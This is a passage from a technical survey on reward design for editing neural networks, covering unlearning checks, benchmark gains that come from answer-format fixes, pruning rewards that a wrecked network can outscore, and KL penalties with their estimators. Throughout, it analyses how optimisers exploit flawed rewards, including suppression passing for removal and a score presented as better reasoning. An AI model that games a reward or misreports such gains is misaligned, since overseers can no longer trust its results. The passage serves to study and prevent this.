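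Another test measures relearning speed, which is how quickly the edited network regains accuracy when trained on a few examples of the forgotten class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few corrective samples reversed apparent forgetting. Gao and colleagues consider relearning time an unsuitable measure because performance on the forgotten data is so easy to recover. Their own probe has a similar weakness, since it scores highly even on a network that never saw the class. The remedy in both cases is to run the same test on a network retrained without the class and compare the results.

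Another check compares the networks' internal representations directly, without training a classifier on top. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) measures how far the unlearned network's representations are from those of the original and from those of a retrained network. This still requires retraining, which takes minutes for a small digit classifier, but nobody can retrain a large language model from scratch to check each edit.

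Whether suppression counts as failure depends on the purpose. It is enough if the designer only needs a classifier that never outputs "7". It fails if the aim is to remove private data or dangerous knowledge, because anyone who has the weights can recover the information by training a new last layer. Malik's reward gives suppression and removal the same score, so a policy-gradient search will tend towards whichever appears more often in its samples. That is probably suppression, since there are many ways to push one output down. Suppression was also quicker in Gao and colleagues' gradient-based experiments, where training on random labels cut accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero within a few iterations but barely changed the probe score at any point.

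### An edit that only fixes the format

Many language-model benchmarks accept an answer only in a particular form. A model that solves the problem but writes the answer in the wrong place gets no credit, so an edit can raise the score by changing where the model writes the answer.

Gan and Isola measured how much of their improvement came from correcting the answer format. Their method, RandOpt, searches at random without a policy gradient and takes a vote among the best noisy copies of a model. They tested it with a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions, using a strict checker that required the answer after a "####" marker. The vote of 50 copies scored 86.7 per cent. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the base model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. On another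 0.7 per cent of questions, the base model had been right and the vote was wrong.

If these are all shares of the full test, the base model scored about 56 per cent under the strict checker, and roughly three-fifths of the newly correct answers were format corrections. The same base model scores 79.8 per cent in the paper's main comparison, presumably with more lenient scoring. RandOpt improves the model by about 7 points there, compared with 31 under the strict checker.

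Even the 12.3 per cent isn't all due to better weights. The comparison is between one answer from the base model and a vote of 50 copies, and voting helps by itself. In the main comparison, a majority vote among the unedited model's answers raised its score from 79.8 to 82.5 per cent.

Gan and Isola found that a large part of the improvement from token-level GRPO on the same test also came from format, so this problem isn't specific to random weight edits. Their later paper, *Iterative RandOpt*, reported 92.9 per cent on GSM8K for a single model with 7 billion weights, but it didn't separate format from reasoning, so we can't attribute the improvement to better mathematics alone.

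Giving most examples the same acceptable label can also look like an improvement. In Dufour and colleagues' chemistry test, plain majority voting with the weaker model never scored above 6.9 per cent, while a vote of selected noisy copies reached 24.9 per cent. But that vote chose the most common class for 76 per cent of the examples, and always choosing that class would have scored 31.9 per cent.

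Format corrections are useful if the user needs that format, but presenting them as better reasoning is misleading. A clearer prompt or a more tolerant checker might have achieved the same thing.

### Checks for an uninformative edit

The simplest check is to test the finished edit on data the search didn't use. Suppose a search tries 5,000 edits that all leave a model's true accuracy at 60 per cent but change which questions it gets right. On a sample of 200 questions, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is about 3.5 points. If errors were independent between edits, the best of the 5,000 would score about 73 per cent by luck, but only about 60 per cent on new questions. Edited copies of the same model share many errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

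The tester has to choose the edit before seeing the test results. Lžičař followed this rule in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, which compared edits selected from a wide search with edits confined to a few fixed directions, using a 7-billion-weight model on an arithmetic puzzle. The confined edits scored higher in two of four test windows and lower in the other two. Choosing edits after seeing the test results gave higher scores, but this would be impossible in real use. Malik's main results pass this check because they come from images that the agent never saw. However, new images of sevens would not expose suppression, because the network suppresses those too.

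Testing an edited model on unrelated tasks helps to detect side effects. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies of each model on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, and found that the rankings agreed less in larger models. A good result on one task is therefore weaker evidence of good results on the others in a large model than in a small one. An edit that does nothing will pass a test for side effects, so the tester also needs evidence that the intended change happened.

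That evidence should come from a second measure that the search never saw. For the digit 7, it could be a linear probe compared with a retrained network. For mathematics, the tester could ask the same questions but require a different answer format. A gain from better reasoning should remain, while a gain from corrected formatting should mostly disappear. For a classification task, the measure could be accuracy averaged across classes. A measure stops being independent once the designer adds it to the reward or uses it to choose among finished edits.

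It also helps to check whether a much simpler change gets the same result. Dufour and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background misleads classifiers. Adding noise to a vision model's weights and fitting a new classifier improved accuracy on the worst-affected group by only 0.3 points, compared with 5 points from adjusting the final class scores with a simple formula, without changing the model's weights. For Malik's task, the equivalent simple change is subtracting a constant from the score for "7".

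Finally, the tester can compare the edit with random edits of equal size. Shuffling the edit's entries within each layer preserves its norm but destroys any pattern the search found. If shuffled versions score as well as the original, the result is evidence only that a disturbance of that size raises the score. Beating the base model is fairly easy in large models, since 64 per cent of Gan and Isola's randomly edited copies of a 32-billion-weight model matched or beat it on GSM8K. The share of random edits that the trained edit beats is a more informative measure.

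A tester who has many high-scoring edits can average them, which largely cancels independent noise and keeps any change they all share. Dufour and colleagues merged 50 selected noisy copies of a 7-billion-weight model this way, and the merged model scored 68.4 per cent on an arithmetic puzzle, against 66.6 for the base model. A vote among 50 selected copies scored about 91 per cent, so almost none of the vote's improvement over the base model came from a weight change that the copies shared.

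## Can the reward be written so that destruction does not pay?

In the digit task, a wrecked network could outscore a working one because the reward added a utility term to a bonus that a wrecked network could also earn. Learned pruning has the same problem. An agent chooses which weights to remove from a trained network to make it smaller or faster, and it receives a reward for accuracy and for savings in size or time. Deleting the whole network saves the most. But a designer can count the savings exactly and usually knows in advance how much to save, so the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

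### A product

He, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *AMC*, trained an agent that goes through an image classifier layer by layer and chooses what share of each layer to remove. It learns by DDPG, a policy-gradient method that trains a second network to predict the reward and adjusts the agent in the direction that raises the prediction. One of their rewards is

R = −Error × log(FLOPs)

where Error is the share of images the pruned network gets wrong and FLOPs is the number of arithmetic operations it needs for one image. A network with an error of 0.30 and 4 billion operations scores −6.6 with natural logarithms. Halving the operations without losing accuracy raises this by only 0.2, and a rise in error from 0.30 to 0.31 would cancel that gain.

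On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network that always gives the same answer is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The table shows how small such a network would have to be to get the same reward as the working network.

| Network | Error | Operations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.30 | 4 billion | −6.63 |
| Half the operations, same accuracy | 0.30 | 2 billion | −6.42 |
| Wrecked, 80% of every layer's channels removed | 0.999 | 160 million | −18.87 |
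| Wrecked, a single filter left | 0.999 | 12,544 | −9.43 |
| Wrecked, break-even size | 0.999 | 765 | −6.63 |

The wrecked network earns the higher reward only below about 765 operations. He et al. let the agent remove at most 80 per cent of any layer's channels. Each layer therefore keeps at least a fifth of its inputs and a fifth of its outputs, which leaves at least about 4 per cent of the operations, far more than 765. However, they describe this limit as a way to speed up the search and report similar results without it.

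The limit hardly matters because of the network's shape. The images are 224 pixels square, so a single filter applied at every second pixel in each direction has 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions and needs at least one operation at each. Any network that still processes the whole image therefore uses too many operations for destruction to raise the reward. Removing every filter would be an exception, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and the reward would be infinite, so the code has to leave something in place.

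The product rewards shrinking more when the network is more often wrong. Halving the operations adds 0.69 to the reward of a wrecked network but only 0.21 to that of the working one. This flaw matters little because restoring accuracy adds far more than either.

He and colleagues tested a version of the reward that counts weights instead of operations, on a ResNet-50 classifier for ten classes. The pruned network's accuracy was 93.55 per cent, against 93.53 before pruning. The original network had about 25.6 million weights, and a network guessing at random would have had to shrink to fewer than four to earn a higher reward.

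Other products are less safe. Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021), in *L2PF*, trained a pruning agent with REINFORCE and the reward

R = (b − drop)/b × log(N/(N − n))

where N is the number of filters in a layer, n is the number removed, drop is the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and b is the drop the designer will tolerate. If the drop exceeds b, the first factor is negative, and removing more filters lowers the reward further. Removing all the filters would make the logarithm infinite, so the formula replaces the second factor with −1 in that case. But the first factor is also negative if removing the layer ruins the network, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. With b = 2 and a drop of 80 points, the reward is (−39) × (−1) = +39. Removing 63 of 64 filters with no loss at all would earn only 4.2.

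The reported results show no sign of this failure, but that may be because the code differs from the printed formula or because the search never sampled the case. The agent decides on each filter separately, so with even odds it would remove all 16 filters of a small layer once in 65,536 attempts on average. Within the normal range, the tolerance worked as intended. As b rose from 1 to 4, compression increased at each step and the pruned networks scored 90.2, 89.9, 89.2 and 88.5 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for the unpruned network.

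Venkatesan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-the-box Channel Pruned Networks*, multiplied relative accuracy by a bell curve centred on the compression they wanted:

R = (A/Aₑ) × exp(−(C − Cₑ)²/2σ²)

Here A is the pruned network's accuracy, Aₑ is the original's, C is the factor by which the network has shrunk, Cₑ is the target factor, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from the target. The reward now penalizes pruning too much as heavily as pruning too little. When trained with PPO, most agents settled near the target size early and then searched for accuracy.

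Even so, a destroyed network can get a higher reward than an untouched one. With a target of 4, σ = 1 and an original network that is 90 per cent accurate, the original gets 0.01, while a network of the right size that guesses at random among ten classes gets about 0.11. A working network of the right size gets close to 1, so destruction isn't the best outcome, but a search that finds destroyed networks first will move towards them.

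### A cap

Gupta, Aravindan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Reinforcement Learning*, set a target for accuracy and a target for sparsity (the share of weights removed), and penalised only shortfalls:

R = −5 × [max(1 − A/A_target, 0) + max(1 − P/P_target, 0)]

A is accuracy and P is sparsity. The reward can't rise above 0, so the agent gains nothing from exceeding either target. The agent used deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and isn't a policy-gradient method, but the same reward could also be used in a policy-gradient search.

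The targets in their tests were 95 per cent accuracy and 60 per cent sparsity. An unpruned network scores −5 even if it meets the accuracy target. A network with all its weights removed and 10 per cent accuracy scores −4.47, so here too the destroyed network scores higher than the unpruned one. A network with the accuracy and sparsity that their standard agent reached scores about −0.17.

The tests varied both the formula and its timing, with three runs each:

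| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capped, paid after every layer | 91.8 ± 2.0 | 70.1 ± 2.3 |
| No cap on accuracy | 91.4 ± 0.7 | 68.3 ± 2.2 |
| No cap on accuracy, cubic growth | 90.7 ± 0.2 | 69.4 ± 2.9 |
| Capped, paid only at the end | 68.0 ± 13.9 | 66.1 ± 12.7 |

Lifting the cap on accuracy made no clear difference, given the standard errors. (The formulas printed for the two uncapped versions have a reversed sign and would reward a loss of accuracy, but the results suggest that the code was right.) Giving the reward only at the end did far more harm. With a mean of 68.0 and a standard error of 13.9, at least one of the three runs must have finished at about 54 per cent accuracy or lower. The formula was the same as in the first row, so the damage came from the difficulty of tracing the loss to the layer whose pruning had caused it.

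Rewarding the agent after every layer can create a new incentive to destroy the network. For one network with 116 layers, Gupta and colleagues saved time by ending an episode once accuracy fell below 0.1 per cent. All the rewards are zero or negative, and the agent tries to maximise their total. If sparsity rises evenly to its target and accuracy stays on target throughout, the 116 rewards add up to about −290. Wrecking the network at the first layer ends the episode with a total no lower than −10. Unless the training also penalised an early end, immediate destruction was the best policy. The agent evidently didn't learn this policy, since the pruned network reached 74.5 per cent accuracy at 59.5 per cent sparsity.

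### A gate

A gate pays for one goal at a time. Balemans, Huybrechts and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Aware Neural Network Pruning Using Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent with rewards of +1 and −1:

- If the pruned network is above its target for operations, the agent earns +1 for using fewer operations than its recent average and −1 for using more.
- If the network meets the target, the agent earns +1 for beating its recent average accuracy and −1 for falling below it.

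Accuracy doesn't count until the network is small enough, so until then the agent can damage the network without penalty. In a test on VGG-16, an image classifier, the target was to remove half the operations. The agent first cut operations regardless of accuracy, then recovered accuracy while staying within the limit on operations. Once a network meets the target, further savings earn no reward, and a ruined network has no advantage over a working one of the same size.

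To recover, the search has to find a network better than its recent ones. If those were all ruined, with 10 per cent accuracy, a network with 12 per cent receives the same +1 as one with 90 per cent. The average then rises, and the next network has to do better. Balemans and colleagues also biased the agent's initial choices towards light pruning, so that it would start from networks that mostly still work.

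The reverse gate rewards accuracy until the network reaches a target, and only then rewards savings. This protects better against destruction, because a wrecked network never gets any reward for being small. In a test on ResNet-56, the agent first brought accuracy above the target and then gradually reduced the number of operations.

### A constraint with a price

A Lagrange multiplier turns a limit into a price that changes during the search. Suppose the designer wants the lowest loss L, a measure of error, from a network that keeps at most a share α of its weights. If the network keeps a share C, the search maximises

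−L − λ(C − α)

where λ is the multiplier, or the price of each unit over the limit. The price itself also changes after each update:

λ ← λ + η(C − α)

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the network is too large and falls when it is smaller than the limit, and implementations usually stop it from going below 0. At a price of 0, only the loss matters.

At any one moment, a Lagrangian reward is still a weighted sum, so destroying the network can raise the reward when the multiplier λ is high. Suppose the unpruned network has a loss of 0.3, a well-pruned one with 20 per cent of the weights has a loss of 0.4, and an empty network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. If the limit is 20 per cent of the weights, the empty network earns a higher reward than the unpruned one once λ passes 2, and a higher reward than the well-pruned one once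 λ passes 9.5. λ would then fall, because the empty network is under the limit, but the search would still have to return to a working network. Balemans and colleagues chose their gate partly because they expected a Lagrangian reward to be hard to tune.

Malik, Haider and colleagues (2021) combined a learned multiplier with PPO in *Neural Network Pruning Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which predates the paper on the digit task. They tested three VGG classifiers, each with limits of 20 and 10 per cent of the weights. All six pruned networks met their limits. Three were more accurate than the originals, and the largest loss was 1.1 points, from 89.2 to 88.1 per cent. Removing the smallest weights by a fixed rule reduced accuracy by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

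These accuracies and the rewards were both measured after fine-tuning, so the agent learned which cuts further training could repair. Some of those cuts might leave the network useless without that training. He et al. instead scored the pruned network before any fine-tuning.

### Taking size out of the reward

The simplest way to stop a search from earning reward by deleting weights is to give no reward for deletion. He and colleagues used R = −Error in their main experiments and enforced the target size by limiting the agent's actions. Before each layer, the code calculates the most that could be removed from the later layers, then makes the agent remove enough from the current one to keep the target within reach.

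For example, suppose three layers have 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 weights, and the agent must remove 70,000 in total but no more than 80 per cent of any layer. It can leave the first layer alone, because the other two can lose 72,000 between them. If it does, it must remove at least 22,000 from the second layer, because the third can lose only 48,000.

This agent removed half the operations from a small classifier called Plain-20, and the resulting network scored 86.4 per cent on validation images before fine-tuning, compared with 79.6 to 84.0 per cent for three hand-written rules. But a fixed size doesn't help if nearly every network of that size performs badly. When He and colleagues tried to keep only a fifth of the weights in an ImageNet classifier, pruning in one step did so much damage that accuracy was no use for guiding the agent. They instead pruned in four stages, to 50, 35, 25 and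 20 per cent of the weights, and fine-tuned after each. The final accuracy was 76.11 per cent, compared with 76.13 per cent before pruning.

*RL-Pruner* (Wang and Kindratenko, 2024) also fixes the total amount of pruning in advance. Its reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and savings, but the search only decides how to divide the pruning among layers. It tries random variations of that division and moves towards the ones that score well. Wang and Kindratenko report removing 60 per cent of the channels in VGG-19 on a 100-class image task, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point.

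In *Bypass Back-propagation*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) pruned language models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They left model size out of the reward and rewarded only low loss. Each removable part of the model, such as an attention head, has a probability of being kept. The search draws a random set of parts to keep, measures the pruned model's loss on ordinary web text, and updates the probabilities with REINFORCE and a moving-average baseline.

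After each update, the method moves the probabilities to the nearest values whose sum is within the budget. If four heads have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and the budget is two heads, it subtracts 0.2 from each, giving 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. This limits the expected number of heads, but a single draw can keep more or fewer. At the end, the method ranks the parts by probability and removes the lowest-ranked share, which fixes the size exactly.

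The search still depended heavily on its starting point. When it removed half of LLaMA-2-7B from a random start, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 160.8. A start based on an existing pruning rule gave 65.2, and a random start with gradually increasing pruning gave 86.6. All three runs used the same reward.

### The same designs on the digit 7

The digit task has no size to fix, but a product and a reverse gate can both be used there. Let U be accuracy on the retained digits and O accuracy on sevens. The product reward could be U × (1 − O). The reverse-gate reward could equal U while U is below 0.92, and 2 − O otherwise. The table shows both rewards for the accuracies from Malik's digit experiment and for a network that always outputs the same retained digit.

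| Network | U | O | Product | Reverse gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.928 | 0.896 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Always gives one retained digit | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| MaskWorld edit | 0.935 | 0 | 0.94 | 2.00 |

The product doesn't solve the problem, since the wrecked network still scores slightly higher than the unedited one. With the gate, the wrecked network scores far below the other two. The gate would also have penalised the partial damage in the two-step ShiftWorld runs, where retained accuracy fell to about 0.80. A network with that accuracy earns a reward of 0.80, which is less than the unedited network earns.

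A gate this tight would be noisy. With Malik's batches of 1,024 images, chance alone would push the unedited network below 0.92 in about one batch in six. A lower threshold would avoid most of those errors but allow more damage. The gate also can't distinguish removal from suppression, because subtracting a large constant from the score for "7" would earn about 2.00 as well.

### What the test data leave out

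All of these rewards measure the network's abilities on particular data, so the search can destroy an ability that those data don't test without lowering the reward. He and colleagues kept the reward's images separate from the final test images, which guards against choices that score well only by chance. Their validation and test accuracies differed by at most 0.4 points. But both sets came from the same collection, so comparing them can't reveal damage to other abilities.

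Abilities that the reward does not measure sometimes survive anyway. He et al. built an object detector on a pruned image classifier, and it scored 68.8 on a standard test, compared with 68.7 using the unpruned classifier. Object detection was never part of the search's reward, but training the detector may have repaired some of the damage from pruning.

The language-model results are less reassuring. With 30 per cent of LLaMA-3-8B removed, Gao and colleagues' method had a perplexity of 39.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 183.9 for SliceGPT, an existing pruning method. It also averaged higher on five question-answering tests, at 52.8 per cent against 51.4. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, Gao and colleagues' method scored 43.6 per cent and SliceGPT scored 53.9. SliceGPT also led on that test at 40 and 50 per cent pruning, by smaller margins.

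Gao and colleagues suggest that pruning with web text alone may have caused the weakness. SliceGPT calibrated on the same text, so the choice of text can't be the whole explanation, but SliceGPT didn't search for the lowest loss on it. Adding HellaSwag-style questions to the reward would probably protect the ability they test, but the designer would have to do the same for every other ability worth keeping, including any that nobody has thought to test.

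## What does a KL penalty on the outputs prevent?

An output KL penalty compares the edited model's replies with the base model's on a set of prompts and lowers the reward for any difference between them. It needs no separate test for each ability worth keeping, and no answer key, because the base model's behaviour serves as the standard.

### The optimum under the penalty

For a single prompt, write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives reply y, π(y) for the edited model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. The search maximises

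J = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the output KL. β is the price of each unit of KL, and has nothing to do with the coefficient β in Malik's reward. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, find the optimum by rewriting R(y) as β log exp(R(y)/β), which lets the two sums merge:

J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)] )

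The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the edit, and the KL divergence can't go below 0, so J is highest when π equals π*. The ideal edited model therefore gives each reply a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). Real weights can't produce every distribution. If they can't produce π*, the best edit is the one whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from π*.

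Z cancels when we compare two replies a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp( (R(a) − R(b))/β )

Suppose a faulty reward gives a nonsense reply 1.0 and a sensible one 0.5, and the base model is a million times less likely to write the nonsense. At the optimum, the two are equally likely when exp(0.5/β) is a million, or β = 0.5/ln(10⁶), about 0.036. If these are the only two replies, the optimum changes with β as follows.

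| β | Share of nonsense at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 21% |
| 0.03 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 99.999% |

As β falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the ideal model goes from almost always sensible to almost always broken. A designer who lowers β gradually may see little change for a long time before the model collapses.

The threshold depends on how unlikely the whole reply is under the base model, and therefore on its length. A reply of 100 nonsense tokens, each a thousand times less likely than a sensible one, is 10³⁰⁰ times less likely than a sensible reply, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0007. Even a weak penalty therefore prevents long gibberish. For a one-word answer that is only ten times less likely than the right one, the threshold is 0.22. The penalty is thus much less effective against short or fluent replies that exploit the reward.

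These figures apply to a search that runs to the optimum. A search that draws eight replies per prompt will rarely draw one with a probability of one in a million, so it may stop long before nonsense dominates the outputs. But updates based on other replies can make that reply more likely even if it is never drawn, because all replies depend on the same weights.

The penalty also limits changes that the designer wants. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the base model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the optimum under the penalty still makes some errors, though usually very few. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, β = 0.1 and a base model that is right 30 per cent of the time, the optimum is right 99.99 per cent of the time. An edit that changes nothing has an output KL of 0, so a high enough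 β makes an uninformative edit the best choice.

### Two directions of KL

The objective above uses KL(edited ‖ base), which averages the log-ratio over replies the edited model writes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes this as the standard penalty for language models. KL(base ‖ edited) averages over replies the base model writes instead. Papers usually call the first "reverse" and the second "forward", but some call the second "reverse", so it is safer to check the formula.

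The difference is clearest when a model is only partly broken. For the nonsense example, the table shows how both divergences change as the edited model writes nonsense more often.

| Share of nonsense | KL(edited ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ edited) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 13.6 | 4.6 |

KL(edited ‖ base) penalizes writing text that the base model is unlikely to write, and the penalty grows as that text becomes less likely. If the nonsense were a trillion times less likely than the sensible reply, the first column of divergences would roughly double. The second would stay the same, because KL(base ‖ edited) penalizes only the loss of the sensible replies.

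*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the optimal policies under both penalties. With KL(base ‖ edited), the optimum is

π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − R(y))

where λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. A reply whose reward is very close to λ can have a high probability even if π₀(y) is tiny. In the nonsense example, the nonsense overtakes the sensible reply at β = 0.25 instead of 0.036, and its share is already 80 per cent at β = 0.1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves the general result: under this penalty, a finite ratio of reward advantage to β is enough for the best-paid option to take over, however rare it was in the base model.

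At β = 0.02, KL(base ‖ edited) does have the advantage of leaving about 4 per cent of replies sensible, compared with about 0.001 per cent under the standard penalty, KL(edited ‖ base). It protects variety because it becomes infinite if the edited model completely stops giving a reply that the base model would give. The standard penalty is bounded when variety is lost. If the base model chooses evenly among 20 good phrasings and the edited model always uses one of them, the standard penalty is only log 20, or about 3.

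*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tried both directions of the KL penalty in token-level training of a 1.7-billion-weight model on mathematics, and KL(edited ‖ base) gave better results. The paper suggests that the other direction kept the model's choices too varied for mathematical reasoning. KL(edited ‖ base) is also usually better for preventing destructive edits, because it becomes large as soon as some of the output turns into nonsense.

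### Only the prompts in the average

When the penalty uses many prompts, it is averaged over the ones the designer chose. If these are all mathematics questions in English, an edit that doesn't change the model's output distribution on them but turns every French reply into gibberish has an output KL of 0.

In practice, an edit that ruins a model's French will often disturb its English as well, because the two share weights. How often this happens has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the penalty's formula. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained language models on mathematics and tested them on both mathematics and college physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained with a correctly implemented KL penalty did better on both kinds of test than those trained with a faulty one. This is some evidence that a penalty on mathematics prompts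 affects behaviour elsewhere, but three neighbouring sciences are a narrow sample of what a language model can do.

The average KL can also stay low when the model does badly on a few prompts in the set. If one prompt in a thousand produces pure nonsense with a KL of 13.8, it adds only 0.014 to the average, and at β = 0.05 it lowers the reward by 0.0007.

The obvious remedy is to add more varied prompts. They don't need correct answers, so ordinary user questions or passages of web text will do. Running the models on them takes extra time.

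The KL penalty should exclude prompts on which the designer wants the output to change. In Malik's digit task, the designer wants the classifier to stop answering "7" on images of sevens, so a penalty on those images opposes the intended edit. Suppose the base model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 on such an image. The smallest KL(edited ‖ base) that removes "7" entirely is log 10, or about 2.3, reached by sharing that probability among the other digits in proportion to what they already had. KL(base ‖ edited) would be infinite because the edited model gives "7" zero probability. Measuring the penalty only on images of the nine retained digits avoids the conflict.

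### KL in a search that scores whole edits

To add the KL penalty to Malik's agent or evolution strategies, the designer only has to apply the edit, run both models on the prompts, compute the output KL, and subtract β times the result from the reward.

A classifier has few enough classes that the KL can be computed exactly. Suppose the digit classifier gives the right digit a probability of 0.93 and divides the rest evenly, while a wrecked version always gives the digit 3 a probability of 1. The output KL on the retained digits is then about 4.3. With Malik's reward at α = 1 and a coefficient of −2 on the sevens, the wrecked network scored 0.11 and the unedited one −0.86. With a KL penalty coefficient above about 0.23, the unedited network would score higher. The targeted edit would keep most of its reward of 0.94, as long as it left the probabilities on the retained digits nearly unchanged.

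A language model has too many possible replies for an exact sum, so the designer samples some from the edited model and estimates the KL from them. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators. Write r = π₀(y)/π(y) for the base model's probability of a sampled reply divided by the edited model's. Then

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition, so its average is exactly the KL divergence. But single values of k1 can be negative, and they vary widely. k2 is never negative and is less noisy when the models are close, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Since r averages to 1 over the edited model's replies, this leaves the average correct. It also makes every value zero or positive, because log r is never greater than r − 1.

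Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's average was off by 0.2 per cent. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true KL, and k2's average was off by 25 per cent.

For a search that scores whole edits, k3 is a good default. The search uses only the estimate's value, and a noisy k1 estimate could be negative by chance, giving a bonus to an edit that should be penalized.

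The replies used to estimate KL have to be random samples from the edited model. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, k3 estimates neither direction of KL. Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategies scored answers made by always taking the most probable next word, so adding this penalty would require randomly sampling new answers.

### When the gradient passes through the estimate

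Token-level reinforcement learning can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as a search over whole edits does, and treat it as a fixed number when updating the weights. Alternatively, it can add the estimate to the training loss and compute its gradient by automatic differentiation, a method GRPO made popular.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that the second method usually gives the wrong gradient, even when the KL estimate is right on average. Changing the weights affects the KL by changing both the log-ratio of each reply and how often the model gives that reply. Automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate captures only the first effect, since the samples are already fixed.

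We can check this with the earlier yes-or-no example, where the base model was evenly split and the edited model said "yes" with probability p = 0.9. The true KL(edited ‖ base) is 0.37, and its derivative with respect to p is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The table shows what each estimator gives on average.

| Estimator | Value | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
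| k1 | 0.37 | 0 | 2.20 |
| k2 | 0.28 | 2.20 | −1.12 |
| k3 | 0.37 | 4.44 | −2.25 |

In the loss, k1 has no effect on average and only adds noise. k2 gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong. k3 has the right value, but its gradient of 4.44 is that of the opposite divergence, KL(base ‖ edited). Tang and Munos prove all three results in general.

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, k1 pushes the edited model back toward the base model, but k3 has the wrong sign and pushes it further away. The edited model already outputs "no" less often than the base model does. k3 gives "no" a penalty of 2.39 and "yes" a penalty of only 0.14, so training makes "no" even rarer. k1 gives "no" a value of −1.61, which acts as a bonus and makes "no" more common.

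Shah and colleagues tested four of these combinations while training models with 7 and 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward but collapsed with k3 in the reward. With k1 in the loss, it was unstable at several settings, including three of the four values of β they tried on the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Training with k3 in the loss was stable but produced worse models than training with k1 in the reward.

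GRPO normally puts k3 in the loss. If each reply were a single choice, setting β with the standard formula would give the wrong threshold, since the nonsense reply would overtake the sensible one at 0.25, not 0.036. But replies have many tokens, and implementations usually sum a separate loss for each one, which ignores how an early token changes the text that follows. Tang and Munos show that this token-by-token version of k3 doesn't give the gradient of either divergence between whole replies, so neither threshold applies exactly.

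The error matters most when the model has moved far from its base model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001, and k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct gradient, because the model stayed close to the base model, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-weight model to imitate a 70-billion-weight one by reducing the KL between them. These models started far apart, and k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradient worked. The penalty is most needed when training is gradually breaking a model, and k3 in the loss is least accurate then because the model has also moved far from its base model.

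All this assumes that the replies come from the current version of the model. Large training runs often use replies from a slightly older version, and then none of the combinations Shah and colleagues tested gives an exact gradient.

### Transformer-squared

*Transformer-Squared* (Sun, Cetin and Tang, 2025) uses a KL penalty while training a small, structured edit to a model's weights. The method starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each with a strength called its singular value. The edit multiplies each singular value by a learned factor, so it can strengthen or weaken existing components but can't add new ones. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this leaves about 0.58 million numbers to train.

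The search is token-level REINFORCE. The model writes an answer and receives +1 if it is correct and −1 if not, and the gradient passes back through the model to the scaling factors. The printed objective is

J = E[ log π(answer) × reward ] − λ KL(edited ‖ base)

where λ plays the role of β. The first term isn't the average reward. Its derivative, with the sampled answers held fixed, is the REINFORCE gradient of the average reward, so the formula makes sense as a recipe for the update, and the intended objective is the one at the start of this section.

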